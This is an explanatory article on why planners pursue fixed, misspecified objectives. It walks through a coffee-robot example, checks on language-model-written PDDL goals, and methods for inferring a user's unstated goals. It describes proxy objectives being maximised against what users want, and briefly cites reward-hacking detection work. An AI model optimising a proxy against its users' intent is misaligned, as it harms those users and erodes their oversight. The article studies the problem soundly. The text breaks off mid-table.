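# Why planners pursue a fixed objective without noticing that it departs from what the user wants, and what could keep them tied to changing human goals

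## What a planner is given and what it can find out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a procedure that takes a description of the world and an objective, and searches for the actions that score best on that objective. In satellite navigation, for example, the map and traffic data describe the world, the destination and a preference for short trips make up the objective, and the route is the result. Other planners schedule freight, put the steps of a robot assembly job in order, or pick moves in chess and Go.

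The planner's description of the world is called a world model. It covers which states exist and what each action does in each state. Observations can correct it. For example, when a road turns out to be closed, the map changes and the planner searches again. The specified objective is the goal or scoring rule that a person wrote beforehand, and observations don't correct it in this way. The user's intent is what the person wants from the task now, whether stated or not. When the two differ, a plan can satisfy the specified objective perfectly and still be useless to the user.

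### States, actions and rewards

The oldest kind of planner, the classical planner, works with lists of facts. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026), a survey from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, defines a classical planning task as four sets, $\langle F, A, I, G\rangle$. $F$ contains every fact that could be true, such as "the truck is at depot B", and a state is the set of facts true at one moment. Each action in $A$ has preconditions and a cost, and makes some facts true and others false. $I$ is the initial state, and $G$ is the set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state containing all of $G$, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. Most research on classical planning assumes that all four sets are fully specified before the search begins.

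Real actions sometimes fail, and outcomes can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. The Markov decision process allows for both. It has a set of states and a set of actions. It has a transition model $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. And it has a reward function $R(s,a)$, a rule that gives each step a number. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came earlier.) Where chance plays a part, a fixed list of actions may go wrong halfway, so the solution is usually a policy $\pi$, which names an action for every state that might come up. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, writes the value of a policy as the total reward to expect from following it. The best policy is the one with the highest value:

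$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0,\pi\right],\qquad \pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi} V_\pi(s_0)$$

A plain goal is a special case, with a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else.

Observations enter this formula through the state and the transition model. If a machine cannot see the whole state (a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it), it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it by Bayes' rule as readings come in. It does not update $R$ this way. In many learning problems, however, the machine starts without a written $R$ and must estimate it from the rewards it receives. One of Murphy's examples is a system that places advertisements on web pages and learns which ones people click. Observation corrects its estimate of how much reward each advertisement brings, but not the decision to use clicks as the reward.

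Explicit planners of this sort are widely used. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) lists route-finding, transport scheduling, construction and manufacturing among their applications. Murphy's December 2025 overview covers newer families, including tree search and model predictive control. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves; AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in, while MuZero learns its own model. Model predictive control plans a short stretch ahead, executes the first action and plans again. Systems such as TD-MPC and DINO-WM do this with world models learned from data. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the self-driving car as an agent that plans by anticipating future states, with a destination to reach and safety constraints to respect throughout the trip. Language-model agents fit this description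 less neatly because they hold a task as words in a running text. But according to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), prompts, predefined objectives and reward functions still drive most of what current AI systems do.

### One errand

Suppose an office robot fetches coffee. Its reward function gives 10 points when a cup of coffee reaches the user's desk and subtracts 1 for every step. The short route takes 4 steps, so the best plan scores 10 − 4 = 6.

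One morning a cleaning trolley blocks the short route. The robot detects it with its camera and updates its world model. The planner then replans, which means it searches again for the best route under the same objective. The best remaining route takes 6 steps and scores 4. The user gets coffee slightly late, but everything has worked as it should.

The next morning the corridor is clear, but the user would now like tea.

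| Situation | Plan the search returns | Score | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee wanted, short route open | Coffee by the short route | 6 | Coffee |
| Coffee wanted, short route blocked | Coffee by the long route | 4 | Coffee, two steps later |
| Tea wanted, short route open | Coffee by the short route | 6 | Nothing of use |

A trolley in the way costs two points. The errand becoming pointless costs none.

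The robot can bring coffee to a user who wants tea even when it has plenty of information. Suppose the user says "tea, please" within range of the microphone, the speech recognition is perfect, and the world model includes a detailed account of how people behave. The robot treats the sentence as an observation and updates its world model. It can now predict that the user will leave a cup of coffee untouched, look annoyed, and perhaps walk to the kitchen. But the search ranks options by reward, and the reward function gives no points for tea and subtracts points for steps. Bringing coffee by the short route scores 6, standing still scores 0, and bringing tea scores −4, so the robot brings coffee.

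The new prediction can even change the plan without making it any better for the user. If the model predicts that the user will head for the kitchen and block the short corridor, the planner will send the coffee the long way round. Information about the user's wish for tea would then help the planner deliver coffee more reliably.

The obvious repair is a rule that switches the goal when the user says "tea". That works, and plenty of real systems have such a command channel. But the robot then depends on the rule to track what the user wants, and the rule covers only the phrases its author thought of. If the user says "I've had too much caffeine today", the reward for coffee stays at 10. Another repair is to reward coffee the user drinks instead of coffee on the desk. The robot's forecast that the cup will go untouched then affects its choice, and it stays where it is. This objective is better,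 but somebody still fixed it in advance, and it still gives no reward for tea.

### Identical specifications give identical plans

The errand is an instance of a general argument. Write $M$ for the world model after all observations so far, $\hat{R}$ for the specified objective and $U$ for the user's intent, expressed as if it were a reward function too. The planner computes

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \hat{R}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

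and $U$ does not appear. Take two users with different intents, $U_1$ and $U_2$, who supply the same $\hat{R}$ to the same planner in the same building. The inputs are identical, so the plans are identical, apart from the way the planner breaks ties. One user wanted coffee. The other wanted something hot before a meeting, wrote "coffee" out of habit, and would have been happier with tea. Both get coffee. If the second user says something revealing along the way, $M$ changes, and the plan changes only if the new $M$ alters which actions earn the most $\hat{R}$.

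The search generates candidate plans, predicts their consequences with $M$, adds up $\hat{R}$ for each and keeps the plan with the highest total. None of these steps calculates the user's loss, which is the difference in $U$ between the plan that is best by $U$ and the chosen plan. $M$ may well predict the user's disappointment, but only as an event like rain or a closed door, with no reward or penalty attached.

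Greater capability alone does not solve this problem. More computing time brings the plan closer to the maximum of $\hat{R}$, and a better model makes the forecasts more accurate, but neither changes which outcomes $\hat{R}$ rewards. Expecting more capable planners to serve their users better therefore assumes that they are also designed to use the model's information about the user when scoring plans, which may be true of a given system.

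One such design is Russell's assistance game, in which person and machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. Uncertainty about the goal is not enough by itself, for a reason that Russell gives and the errand can illustrate. Suppose the robot gives coffee a 70% probability and tea 30%. It could average the two into a single objective that assigns 7 to coffee and 3 to tea. Coffee then scores 7 − 4 = 3, tea scores −1, and the robot brings coffee. Averaging loses nothing if the robot can never get more evidence about the user's wishes. But suppose it can ask by taking one extra step. Asking and then bringing the right drink scores 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, which beats 3. A planner that has already averaged its objective misses this gain because the objective is fixed again, and no answer would change the 7 and 3. For Russell, the main distinction is whether the machine keeps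 receiving information about preferences from the person while it runs.

### Wiener's warning and the standard model

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for people to step in once they have started. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that anyone using such a machine should first make certain that its goal is the one people actually want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A person may be able to correct a bad objective by hand if they are watching, understand what is going on and can reach the switch. Wiener expected all of that to get harder as machines outpaced their operators, who might lack the information to intervene until it was too late.

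Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, uses the term "standard model" for the usual arrangement, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Planners, reinforcement learning, control theory and much of economics share it. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine could not be certain of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and they used probability to represent both. Russell finds it odd that they still assumed the machine knew the objective perfectly.

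That assumption is harmless for puzzles and board games, as Russell grants, since the rules of chess define winning. It is much less plausible for recommending a medical treatment, where the wishes of patient, family and doctors are unknown at the outset and vary from case to case. Russell also argues that sufficiently capable machines with fixed objectives would put human control at risk. The errand supports only the more modest claim that a fixed objective can depart from the user's intent without any sign in the planner's score.

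### Agents that change their own goals

Planning researchers know that fixed goals are a limitation, and for decades they have built agents that drop, revise or choose goals while running. This work does not settle the matter because of what triggers the agents to change their goals.

In the modest version, execution monitoring, the agent compares what it observes with what the plan predicted and replans when they disagree, which is enough to handle the trolley. Goal reasoning also lets the agent pick a different goal. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) reviews a US Naval Research Laboratory group's work on a four-step loop. Along with the plan, the planner supplies the states it expects after each action. The agent checks each observation against the expected state. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, formulates a new goal if one seems warranted, and then decides which of its pending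 goals to pursue.

Aha's group installed this loop on a small underwater vehicle and sent it to survey part of Chesapeake Bay. During the survey, the researchers simulated an unexpected surface vessel that gave off engine noise. In some runs it also gave off sonar pings, a sign that it was hunting the vehicle. When the vehicle detected pings, it retreated to a safe point, and it resumed the survey once they stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six in the water.

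When the coffee robot runs the same loop, it is where the plan predicted after each step, and after the fourth there is coffee on the desk. Nothing mismatches, so the loop never gets past its first check. If "tea, please" does register as a surprise, the agent might correctly explain it as the user having changed their mind. What it did next would depend on whether anyone had written a rule for that case. Similarly, in the underwater trials, engine noise without pings counted as a mismatch, and the vehicle correctly explained it as a vessel nearby, but it formed no new goal because only the pings had a rule attached.

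A second system in Aha's review, which flies simulated drones alongside a human fighter pilot, makes the division explicit. It monitors for seven kinds of discrepancy, all concerning the battle, including incoming missiles, low fuel, violated expectations and targets of opportunity. The pilot can also change the goal by a separate route, but has to issue a command to do so. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and lists as an open problem how to keep an agent's goal changes consistent with what its operator intends.

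An agent can change goals without following the user, because those goals may only be ways to earn a fixed reward. In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml asked whether an agent needs a separate goal-reasoning component. They built a grid world in which a harvester gains 50 points for each load of food it brings to base, loses 1 per move and loses 10 for meeting an enemy. Their planner samples possible versions of the partly hidden map, solves each one, and takes the action with the best average result. In one run, the harvester was heading for food at position 7, found some at position 4, and took that back to base instead. In another, it gave up on food that obstacles had sealed off. The reward function stayed the same throughout, and the harvester's apparent goals were whatever currently earned the most under it. These small demonstrations do not show that every goal-reasoning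 system works this way. They do show that an agent's apparent goals can change while the reward for food stays at 50, and that reward would stay the same even if the owner stopped wanting food.

Recent systems layer goals in a similar way. In *NavHarness* (2026), a navigation agent told to head for a yellow chair and then turn left may run into a staircase instead. It then sets itself the corrective goal of returning to the corridor, and the original instruction constrains that goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* separates an agent's goals, which may change, from its mission, which need not. Pozanco and colleagues describe a method that generates new goals during execution, for instance when a delivery truck has burned more fuel than planned. The method weighs how close a candidate goal is to the original one, how well it fits the actions already taken, and how much effort it would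 take to reach. The truck might deliver one package instead of two. This is sensible when circumstances have made the original goal impractical. When the user has changed their mind, closeness to the original goal is not a reason to choose a new one. If a user asked for coffee but now wants tea, half a cup of coffee is closer to the original request than a cup of tea, but it isn't what the user wants.

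Agents that can refuse orders may still pursue a goal the user no longer wants. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) gives a planner built-in directives, each a test that is true or false in a given state, such as whether the agent is inside a hazard zone. When a plan would violate a directive, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command, while the other repairs the plan to reach the user's goal more safely. Neither version violated a directive in the experiments. The directives protect against dangerous orders, but they too are specified in advance, and the ones tested concern hazard zones and monsters. They would not stop an agent from fetching coffee the user no longer wants.

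A planner's rule for dropping a goal can formally depend on what the user wants. Usually the rule depends on whether the goal has been achieved. The reasoning cycle in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), for example, drops each goal once the agent's beliefs imply that it has been achieved. But Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) gives a formal account in which one agent can hold an intention relative to its beliefs about what another agent intends. A robot built on that pattern would keep the goal "deliver coffee" only while it believed the user wanted coffee. The difficulty would then be forming that belief correctly. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a more practical approach, tested in a simulator for urban search and rescue. A human trainer watches the system select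 its goals and can replace a goal with another, after which the system revises its selection rules to choose as the trainer did in similar situations. This approach requires a person who is watching and objects in time, and the revised rules record what the trainer wanted on that occasion, which can go out of date like any other specification.

### Wrong, incomplete, out of date

A specified objective can depart from the user's intent in three ways, and Wiener's article happens to have an example of each.

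The goal may be wrong from the start, as when the programmer in the errand example enters the wrong desk number. Wiener imagined training a machine for nuclear war on a war game whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. The machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

Or the goal may be incomplete, correct in what it includes but missing something the user cares about. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The wish left out the son, just as the coffee robot's objective leaves out the freshly mopped floor on the short route.

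The goal may also have been right at first and changed since. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This could equally be an example of an incomplete goal. The owner wanted to make money all along, and "as many bottles as possible" was a proxy, an objective that stands in for the intent and captures only part of it. The proxy worked well while bottles sold, but a fuller objective that included demand would have stopped the machines. The switch from coffee to tea is a clearer example of a changed goal, because what the user wanted changed.

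Coffee on the wrong desk, coffee carried across the wet floor and coffee for someone who wants tea all score 6, assuming that the wrong desk is equally near. They differ in when someone could catch the fault. A careful reader of the specification could spot the wrong desk number before the robot moved. The reader could in principle foresee the wet floor too, but this is harder because the specification doesn't mention it. No inspection beforehand could have found the change to tea, because "coffee" was correct when the programmer wrote it. Only information that reaches the objective after the robot has started work can correct that fault.

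## Correct plans for wrongly stated goals

A wrong desk number is in the specification before the robot moves, so in principle a check could catch it. Planning software does run strict checks before anyone carries out a plan, but they compare the plan with the written goal, which contains the wrong number, so they miss the error. This problem has become more pressing as researchers use language models to write goals.

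### From a request to a valid plan

Most classical planners take their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task between two files. The domain file defines the possible facts and the actions, and the problem file lists the particular task's objects, initial state and goal. Writing these files takes training, so researchers have built pipelines in which a language model does part of the writing. The user describes the task in ordinary words, the model writes the problem file (often with an expert's domain file in its prompt), and a planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan. A validator, usually VAL, then checks the plan.

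Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, include a task with three blocks and a robot arm that holds one block at a time. Block b1 stands alone on the table, and b2 sits on b3. The user asks the robot to turn each tower upside down, so b3 should end up on b2 and b1 should stay where it is. Suppose a language model writes the goal in one of three ways:

| Goal in the problem file | Shortest plan | VAL's result | What the user gets |
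|---|---|---|---|
| b3 on b2, b2 on the table, b1 on the table | Take b2 off b3, put b2 down, pick up b3, stack b3 on b2 | Valid | The tower upside down |
| b3 on b1 | Take b2 off b3, put b2 down, pick up b3, stack b3 on b1 | Valid | b3 on the wrong block |
| b2 on b3 | No actions, since this is already true | Valid | Nothing moves |

VAL starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's preconditions hold, applies its effects and goes on to the next action. Write $T(\pi, I, D)$ for the state that plan $\pi$ reaches from the initial state $I$ under the domain file's rules $D$. If every action was possible, the last test is

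$$T(\pi, I, D) \supseteq G$$

which means that the final state contains every fact in the goal $G$. The user's request appears nowhere in this test, just as $U$ appears nowhere in the planner's calculation. VAL would reject a plan that picked up b3 with b2 still on top of it. The planner would report a failure if the goal demanded b2 on b3 and b3 on b2 at once. A goal that names the wrong block triggers neither error.

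### How often the written goal is right

Zuo and colleagues built the Planetarium benchmark to measure this kind of mistake. It contains 145,918 task descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file, from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. When they tested GPT-4o in 2024, 94.4% of its problem files were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. Some errors had little to do with what the user meant. The models tended to declare object types in domains that have none, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored these declarations.

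Many different files can correctly describe the same task, so the benchmark's algorithm counts two files as equivalent if renaming the objects turns one task into the other, with the same initial state and the same set of acceptable final states. In the blocks example, adding "b3 has nothing on top of it" to the first goal in the table doesn't change the task, because it follows from the rest of the goal. Leaving out "b1 on the table" does change the task, because b1 could then end up on top of b3, so the file counts as wrong. Yet the shortest plan for this looser goal doesn't move b1, so the user would still get the arrangement they asked for.

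*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, still cites the 2024 scores of 24.8% to 34.2% and calls semantic correctness the principal challenge in generating PDDL. Newer models score much higher on Planetarium, but how well they do on harder problems is less clear.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran a full pipeline with five checks. The problem file had to parse, conform to the domain file and be solvable, and the resulting plan had to pass VAL. Then a critic, which was another call to a language model, compared the file with the user's description, which no other check used. If any check failed, the pipeline sent feedback to the model that wrote the file, allowing up to three attempts in all.

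In the main runs, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the files from a prompt that included one worked example from the same domain. On 60 Planetarium problems, the checks accepted 58.3% of the files, and 41.7% matched the benchmark's reference file. Another 60 problems used PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds durations, numerical quantities and a "metric" to minimise or maximise. On these, the checks accepted 73.3% of the files, but only 6.7% matched.

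The critic was a weak safeguard. The researchers read 24 of the outputs and judged whether each was faithful to the description, and the critic agreed with them in 13 cases. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. For one accepted file, the user had asked for a rover to take a soil sample and send the results to its lander, and to "minimize the recharge counter". The file set the counter to zero and gave the right goal for the sample, but contained no instruction to minimise anything. A planner given that file could recharge the rover any number of times without making its plan worse by the file's criteria.

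An appendix reports the same experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the results when the prompt included the worked example. "Equivalent" is Planetarium's test, which doesn't cover the PDDL 2.1 problems. "Same structure" is a stricter test that requires the objects, initial facts, goal facts and metric to all match the reference, though the names of objects can differ.

| Problems | Model | Accepted by all checks | Equivalent to the reference | Same structure as the reference |
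|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1-mini | 58.3% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 91.4% |
| Planetarium | Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.3% | no test | 6.7% |
| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | no test | 13.3% |
| PDDL 2.1 | Opus 4.7 | 100% | no test | 21.7% |

Rosa and colleagues warn that a file can fail the structural comparison and still be a sound version of the task, so the last row doesn't show that Opus 4.7 misstated the task four times out of five. In their Planetarium results without the worked example, all of Opus 4.7's files were equivalent to the reference, yet 23.3% failed the structural comparison. The PDDL 2.1 files can differ in more places, including every numerical starting value and the exact expression in the metric. Some of the failures are surely real mistakes, since the researchers list missing and incorrect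 metrics among the common errors. The number is unknown because the manual audit covered only 24 files, all from GPT-4.1-mini.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report much better results with models of roughly GPT-4.1-mini's generation. They asked colleagues at Filuta AI, a company that uses planners to test video games, to write test goals in plain language. More than half of the 90 goals came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL. Six models, including o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly.

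Several differences in the set-up help to explain the gap between these scores and 41.7%:

- The models wrote only the goal. The domain file and the list of objects were in the prompt, and in game testing the software can read the initial state straight from the game. GPT-4.1-mini had to write the objects, the initial state, the goal and any metric, and an error in any of them could spoil the match.
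- A PDDL expert looked at every goal that didn't match a reference exactly and accepted it if it meant the right thing.
- Half of the 90 goals, such as "jump ten times", were impossible to express in the domain supplied. For these, the correct answer was to say so.
- Most of the goals were short. When the researchers tried putting whole problem files into the prompt, accuracy dropped on the large ones.

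Most of each model's errors came from misjudging whether a goal could be expressed at all, and each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 that couldn't be. Suppose a model dropped "with a shotgun" from the goal "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun". The planner would find some way to eliminate the bot, VAL would accept the plan, and the tester would believe that the shotgun worked. An early version of the prompt produced many more errors of this kind. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, which made refusing an acceptable answer.

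### Repairing a goal with feedback

Error messages from a planner are useful when a file won't run. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which a language model lists the package, the truck and the destination but omits the road between two places. No plan exists, the planner's output identifies the missing link, and the model adds it. If the model had written the wrong destination, the planner would have found a plan and returned no error. *PDDLCoder* (2026) therefore treats a solvable file whose plan conflicts with the meaning of the task as a separate kind of failure, which needs different tools from syntax errors and unsolvable files.

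Feedback can also make a good file worse. On 60 of Rosa and colleagues' problems about depots, logistics and satellites, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files with the same structure as the reference fell from 71.7% on the first attempt to 65.0% after the repairs.

Revising a plan to fix an error could also lose part of the request. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans for several machines at once. In its main example, the user wants two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. The direct routes cross, and the trucks would reach the crossing at the same moment. When a plan breaks a constraint, the system reports the broken constraint to the language model, which revises the plan. Sending the trucks one after the other would avoid the collision but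 take about 28 seconds, breaking the time limit. Without a time limit, such a plan could pass every check unless the model had also recorded "in parallel" as a constraint.

The same system has a partial defence against such losses. The language model translates each request twice, once into a plan structure and once into a list of timing constraints, and an algorithm looks for contradictions between the two. In the truck example, the first plan had a robot arm unloading the trucks while they were still on the road, but the constraints required unloading to wait for arrival. The algorithm catches this contradiction without running a simulation. With GPT-5, Dai and colleagues' system satisfied the original request in 87.9% of trials. But the same language model produces both translations, so if it makes the same mistake in both, the algorithm won't detect it.

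Another option is to ask the user. *Foundation Models for Logistics* (2025) describes a system that estimates the probability that it has identified the user's goal correctly. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system asks a question, such as whether to minimise cost or time, before passing a goal to the planner. This should catch many misreadings, but it helps less when the system correctly understands a request that misstates what the user wants.

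### Users with a mistaken picture of the machine

People choose a goal by imagining what the machine will do with it. If they are wrong about the machine, they can state the goal exactly as they intended and still get something they don't want. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good leaves and hadn't considered that the robot might use any others.

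To make this precise, let $G^H$ be the goal the user states and $G^*$ the full set of facts the user wants to be true at the end. Let $I^R$ and $D^R$ be the initial state and action rules in the robot's own model. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan $\pi$ satisfies

$$T(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad\text{but}\quad T(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

The validator checks the first half, as described earlier. No validator can check the second half, which is the one that matters to the user, because nobody has written down $G^*$.

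Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the robot is bound to fail if it asks, "Is tea all you need?" The user would say yes without thinking to mention that tea should contain water, because nobody imagines it being made any other way. Asking about one particular fact ("Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?") works better, but a task may involve dozens of facts, and asking about all of them would be tedious.

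Their solution uses a plan supplied by the user. Suppose the user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top shelf and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which the user doesn't know, so the plan is useless as a set of instructions. It is still good evidence about the goal. If the robot simulates the plan in the user's picture of the world, with initial state $I^H$ and rules $D^H$, it gets the final state that the user expected. Everything the user wants must be in that state:

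$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq T(\pi^H, I^H, D^H)$$

where $\pi^H$ is the user's plan. If the robot can reach the whole expected state by some route of its own, it does so and needs no questions. Otherwise it has to find out which of the facts matter. It gives each fact $f$ a probability of belonging to the goal:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat{\pi}^*_f)|}$$

Here $C$ counts the steps in a plan, $\hat{\pi}^*_f$ is the shortest plan, in the user's picture, that achieves both the stated goal and $f$, and $\beta$ sets how closely we assume the user sticks to short plans. This assumes that people don't usually take extra steps for no reason. Fetching a ladder is unnecessary if any tea will do, but it makes sense if the user wants the good leaves on the top shelf. Both "good leaves" and "the ladder was used" therefore get a high probability. The robot asks whether the ladder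 matters, learns that it doesn't, and finds another way to reach the good leaves.

In this example the method needed 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested it on 25 problems from planning competitions, after deleting one fact from each goal and some of the rules from the simulated user's picture. In 13 of these problems the robot needed no questions, because it could reach everything the user expected. In the hardest case it asked about 29 of 55 facts on average. The method saved few questions in the blocks problems, which had only three to eight facts to ask about.

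### When no reward function will do

Reward functions raise the same difficulty. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but confuses the two switches, believing, for example, that the left one is safe when the right one is.

Here $R(s,a)$ attaches rewards to actions, and the machine can take no more actions once it reaches an end state, so all the reward comes from pressing a switch. The supervisor thinks the left switch leads to safety and will approve only a reward function that favours it. The machine then maximises the reward by pressing left and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that favoured the right switch would lead to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake, so no reward function both passes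 the supervisor's inspection and leads to safety.

The example depends on rewarding the press of a switch. If the supervisor could instead reward reaching the safe state, the machine would use its accurate model to choose the right switch, and the confusion would do no harm. This is a reason to specify outcomes instead of actions where possible. But it helps only with outcomes the supervisor thinks to mention, and people tend to leave out whatever they believe will happen anyway.

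Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore treat the reward function as a clue to the user's expectations. An expectation is a constraint on how often the machine visits certain states. For example, "never enter the puddle" requires a frequency of zero, and "reach the exit" requires one above zero. The user considers a reward function good enough if, in their own model of the world, every policy they think might result from it meets all their expectations. Such a reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the machine's model breaks an expectation.

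Their algorithm works backwards from the reward function, assuming that the machine knows the user's picture of the world:

1. It finds the policies that would be optimal in the user's picture. A state that none of them visits might be forbidden. A state that all of them visit might be part of the goal.
2. It searches the machine's real model for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal state. If there is one, the machine can use it without asking anything.
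3. If there isn't, it finds the policy that breaks these restrictions as little as possible and asks the user about the states where they break, for example "Do I need to avoid this one?"
4. It drops the restrictions the user doesn't care about, makes the others binding and searches again.

The first step relies on the fact that the user has already approved the reward function. They would have written a different one if any policy they foresaw went through a forbidden state. The search in the second and third steps is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

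In five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. An older method of choosing questions solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit. The researchers also tried a simplified version of inverse reward design, which uses no questions and infers the author's intent from a written reward function. Its policies broke between about one and six expectations on average. Because the researchers left out the method's main inference step to save time, this result is weak evidence of how the full version would perform.

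The new algorithm never chooses a policy that breaks an expectation, provided its assumptions hold. In the experiments, the machine had the simulated user's exact picture of the world, and a program used the known solution to answer its questions truthfully. A real machine would have to learn its user's picture of the world, and could also get that wrong.

### Stops the user thought were unavoidable

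Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues relax the first of these assumptions in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*. They study a common case, in which the user leaves something out because they think it is bound to happen. In their example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist also wants to walk through the city centre, but doesn't mention it because they don't know about the metro and think every route goes through the centre. The agent takes them by metro, so the plan achieves the stated goal but the tourist doesn't see the centre.

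A bottleneck is a state that lies on every possible path to the goal. The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's model of the city, but not in the agent's. The method starts with a set of models the user might have, which can include every model that the task's states allow. It collects the bottlenecks from all of them as possible unstated subgoals, then works out which combinations the agent could achieve on the way to the goal. If the agent can achieve all of them, it does so without asking the user.

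Otherwise, the order of the questions matters. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is best to ask first about the bottlenecks the agent can't pass through. If the user needs one of them, no plan will work and the questions can stop. If not, the agent can disregard that bottleneck, having settled something it would have had to settle eventually. The method then computes the sequence of questions about the remaining candidates with the lowest expected cost.

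On mazes with 64 squares, this took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when the agent asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms of the same size, both approaches needed 3.2 questions. The preparation is also slow, taking over five minutes for a grid of 64 squares.

The researchers then showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single targeted question. In the first scenario, a tour that was supposed to pass the port, the more inquisitive robot asked 22 questions. In the second, an office coffee errand, the user expected dark roast from the shelf, believing that the robot couldn't reach the light roast in the fridge or pantry. Overall, 68.5% of participants said they would buy the robot that asked one question. The preference was statistically significant for the tour but not for the coffee errand,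 where the other robot asked only five questions.

The method assumes that users always answer correctly, and the study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants' choices matched the best way of carrying out the task only 68.1% of the time, and on the question about loading the coffee beans nearly everyone chose differently. Tulli and colleagues take these mismatches as a sign that people picture the task differently from the robot, which is the situation their method is for. But someone who misunderstands the task may also answer questions about it incorrectly. The method also assumes that the unstated subgoals stay the same while the agent asks its questions and acts on the answers. If the tourist says the city centre matters and then gets tired halfway there, the agent will still take them through it.

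## Objectives that leave out something the user values

The tourist's agent skipped the city centre because the stated goal didn't mention it, so the tourist missed one walk. An omission can do far more harm when the thing left out needs the same money, time or space as something the objective rewards. The planner can then keep raising its score by diverting those resources from what was left out.

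In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens and how bad it gets. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and the user wants more of each. For a video site, these might be advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The specified objective is a proxy that includes only $J$ of them, perhaps the easiest to measure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) also treats a user's prompt to an AI agent as a proxy, one that leaves out some requirements, assumed constraints and alternatives the user has already rejected.

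### An objective that helps before it harms

In the model, a state $s$ lists the level of every attribute, and the user's value $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. The planner starts from the existing state and changes it gradually, raising its proxy score towards the highest achievable level.

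Suppose a café has 10 hours of staff time a day to divide between making drinks ($a$) and cleaning ($b$). The owner values a split at $\ln a + \ln b$, so each extra hour on either task is worth less than the one before, and spending almost no time on one of them is disastrous. The owner gives the planner a proxy that rewards only $a$.

| Hours on drinks (the proxy) | Hours on cleaning | Owner's value |
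|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
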